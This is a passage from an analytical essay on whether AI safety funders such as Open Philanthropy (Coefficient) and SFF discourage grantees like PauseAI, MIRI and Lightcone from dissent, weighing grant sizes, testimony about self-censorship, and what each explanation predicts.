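Capacity explains another part of the difference. PauseAI's most ambitious plan would cost $3.5 million a year. Even if Coefficient had paid for all of it, Epoch's October grant would have been 6.5 times as large. Lack of money might explain why PauseAI spent about $200,000 a year instead of $3.5 million, but a funder with no objection to pause campaigns might still have refused to pay for such rapid growth. But groups used to scarcity may plan too modestly, so the $3.5 million could understate what PauseAI could eventually have used.

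Epoch's donors provide a better comparison because the organization is the same. SFF gave it $451,000 in October 2026, about 2% of what Coefficient gave that month. SFF has a much smaller budget and may have thought Epoch needed little more money. Neither Epoch's work nor hostility to dissent can explain the fiftyfold difference. A group that relies on smaller funders will usually stay small even if the largest funder has nothing against it.

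This makes the size explanation plausible for protest groups and lobbies, although it doesn't prove that anyone is withholding money because of their opinions. The explanation fits MIRI less well, because its old reserves and new gifts mean it could afford to grow faster than many organizations the largest funder supports.

### Groups nobody sees

Funder pressure might have most of its effect before there is a dissenting organization to observe. A group that drops a controversial project to keep its grant no longer looks like a dissenter, and one that never starts can't appear in any list of survivors.

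Habryka described this mechanism in 2024. He thought Open Philanthropy would gradually give less to grantees who failed to "get the hint" to avoid controversy, rather than tell them to avoid it. He had also heard that several organizations received strong hints that they could lose all their funding if they entered certain areas. He said Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that such a rule existed, with occasional exceptions for organizations that did only a little of the unwelcome work.

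A funder can influence founders without any hints. Coefficient launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to recruit founders of AI safety organizations, and published a list of projects it wanted. According to Manifund, it offered from $200,000 for a new project to more than $200 million for one that was ready to expand. Someone deciding between a project on that list and a pause campaign can see that the listed project will be easier to fund. Publishing the list is reasonable and saves applicants time, but it probably means fewer people try something else.

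One small grant round suggests how many projects outsiders never hear about. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a program run under Manifund, distributed $1 million among 33 of 581 applications. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so 58 endorsed projects received nothing from the round. Funding all 91 at the average grant of $30,303 would have cost about $2.8 million. Some of these projects may have found money elsewhere, and it is unclear how many aimed to slow AI development. Most of the 58 would probably have gone without this money whatever the largest funder thought of them.

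Hidden pressure is difficult to disprove. When other forum users asked a group of critics for examples of people whom the movement's funders had discouraged from criticizing it, the group replied that there were few because discouraged people don't publish. That is true, but there would also be few examples if hardly anyone felt discouraged. The argument therefore depends on whether people describe what they held back and why.

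### Testimony about self-censorship

The most detailed account predates the current dispute over pausing AI. In 2021, Luke Kemp and a co-author published a paper criticizing the methods and assumptions of research on existential risk. More than 20 people reviewed drafts, about half of them chosen because the authors expected them to disagree. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, privately warned that criticizing central figures in effective altruism could cost people their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. A few tried to stop the paper's publication.

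The authors asked for evidence that Open Philanthropy would react this way and didn't find enough to justify the fear. They published the paper, and a prominent member of the movement then publicly offered to help fund more criticism. Their account is good evidence that fear of the funder affected how some scholars behaved, but not that the funder would have punished anyone. The dispute concerned academic research, so it may not show how a group lobbying for AI laws would behave.

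Habryka largely abandoned Lightspeed Grants. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund it had hurt, but that years of discouragement had mattered more, mostly from casual conversations with the funder's staff and people close to them. This is one of the clearest examples of a grantee changing its work in response to a funder's attitude. Still, giving up Lightspeed didn't require Lightcone to change its public position on AI.

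He had less direct evidence about other organizations. His impression was that FAR AI, a research nonprofit, resented Open Philanthropy's efforts to steer it toward training people and away from research it considered important. FAR AI's staff would be better sources on this.

Another critic, who was more tolerant of political caution than Habryka, wrote that Open Philanthropy had restrained several attempts to explain AI risk directly to policymakers, and that people close to the funder felt they should check with others before speaking or acting. The critic expected Open Philanthropy to reply that the people involved were too inexperienced, and conceded that its caution may sometimes have prevented harm. The critic also thought the active blocking had become less severe. These concessions make the account more credible, but outsiders can't check it without the names of the blocked projects.

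Other people remember the same period differently. In a later argument about forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, one person described Open Philanthropy as politically controlling. Another doubted this, based on their own experience in 2022, but acknowledged that other social circles might have been different. Both could be right, since a researcher who already agreed with the funder would have had little reason to notice any pressure.

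Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, responded to such complaints by sharing a colleague's collection of examples in which Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees had criticized leading AI companies. The first version mistakenly included journalists at Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had not funded. The examples show that grantees could criticize the companies, but they can't show how many people kept quiet.

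Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its own critics, but he guessed that criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could very well affect whether a grant succeeded. Muehlhauser replied to several of his other points but not to this one. Moskovitz's later offer to Lightcone Commons is evidence against Habryka's guess, though a small grantee might not expect the same treatment as one of the best-known people in the field.

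Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, that other donors could pay for such work, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Such a political limit gives applicants a reason to change how they present themselves, but nobody has documented a group that did so because of it.

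The clearest case of someone losing a grant over speech involves SFF. Manifund reported that on October 3, 2026, a few days after announcing its main recommendations, SFF withdrew its recommendation for a grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It cited public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Tallinn and Moskovitz were the round's two funders. It is unclear whether the statements concerned AI strategy, or whether one funder objected more than the other.

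The company that runs SFF's rounds also declined to arrange some grants that its evaluators had recommended, saying it didn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". A confrontational protest group that reads this has a good reason to moderate its language, so SFF, the alternative to the largest funder, can also put pressure on organizations.

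How organizations changed after losing a grant is some evidence of funder pressure, but it is hard to interpret. MIRI became a campaigning organization after its last Open Philanthropy grant, and Lightcone helped publicize *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book after losing Open Philanthropy's support. Both became more outspoken once they had no grant to lose, which is what we would expect if the money had been holding them back. But AI systems improved quickly in those years, and many people who kept their grants also became more alarmed. MIRI also attributed its change to the failure of its main research project, and it had already gone against its funder's wishes by keeping research private while it was still receiving grants.

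Surveys have not filled the gap. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees about the risk of extinction, when advanced AI would arrive and how to divide resources, and published answers from 59 people. There doesn't appear to be a comparable survey of grantees on whether fear of losing money changed what they said. Even if the organizers had asked attendees that question, they would have missed most people who had given up on the field.

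### Losing or regaining the funder

The four explanations lead to different expectations when the largest funder leaves a group or returns to it.

| If pressure is... | A group that loses the funder should... | A group that regains the funder should... |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Keep its strategy and replace most of the money | Accept the money and keep saying the same things |
| Strong, unless another patron helps | Close or give in when its runway ends, unless it finds a new patron | Become much safer, and more reluctant to risk losing the funder again |
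| Mainly a limit on size | Stay open with fewer staff or cheaper methods | Grow quickly without changing its demands |
| Mainly hidden | Become more outspoken, while other grantees become more cautious | Avoid some criticism or projects, often without announcing it |

Lightcone's history fits several rows, because it shrank, found other donors and kept criticizing the funder. Nobody knows whether its loss of funding made other grantees more cautious, but Habryka believed that the rule also excluded several rationality training programs and community groups in the Czech Republic. If so, organizations that did a small amount of similar work would have had a reason to drop it quietly.

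MIRI is now the main example of a group that regained support. If it uses Moskovitz's $10 million to expand and still demands a halt, that would fit either weak funder pressure or pressure that limits a group's size. If it softens its criticism of Anthropic but not of other companies, hidden pressure would be more likely, unless Anthropic's behavior had also changed. A smaller grantee without MIRI's reserves might respond more strongly to funder pressure.
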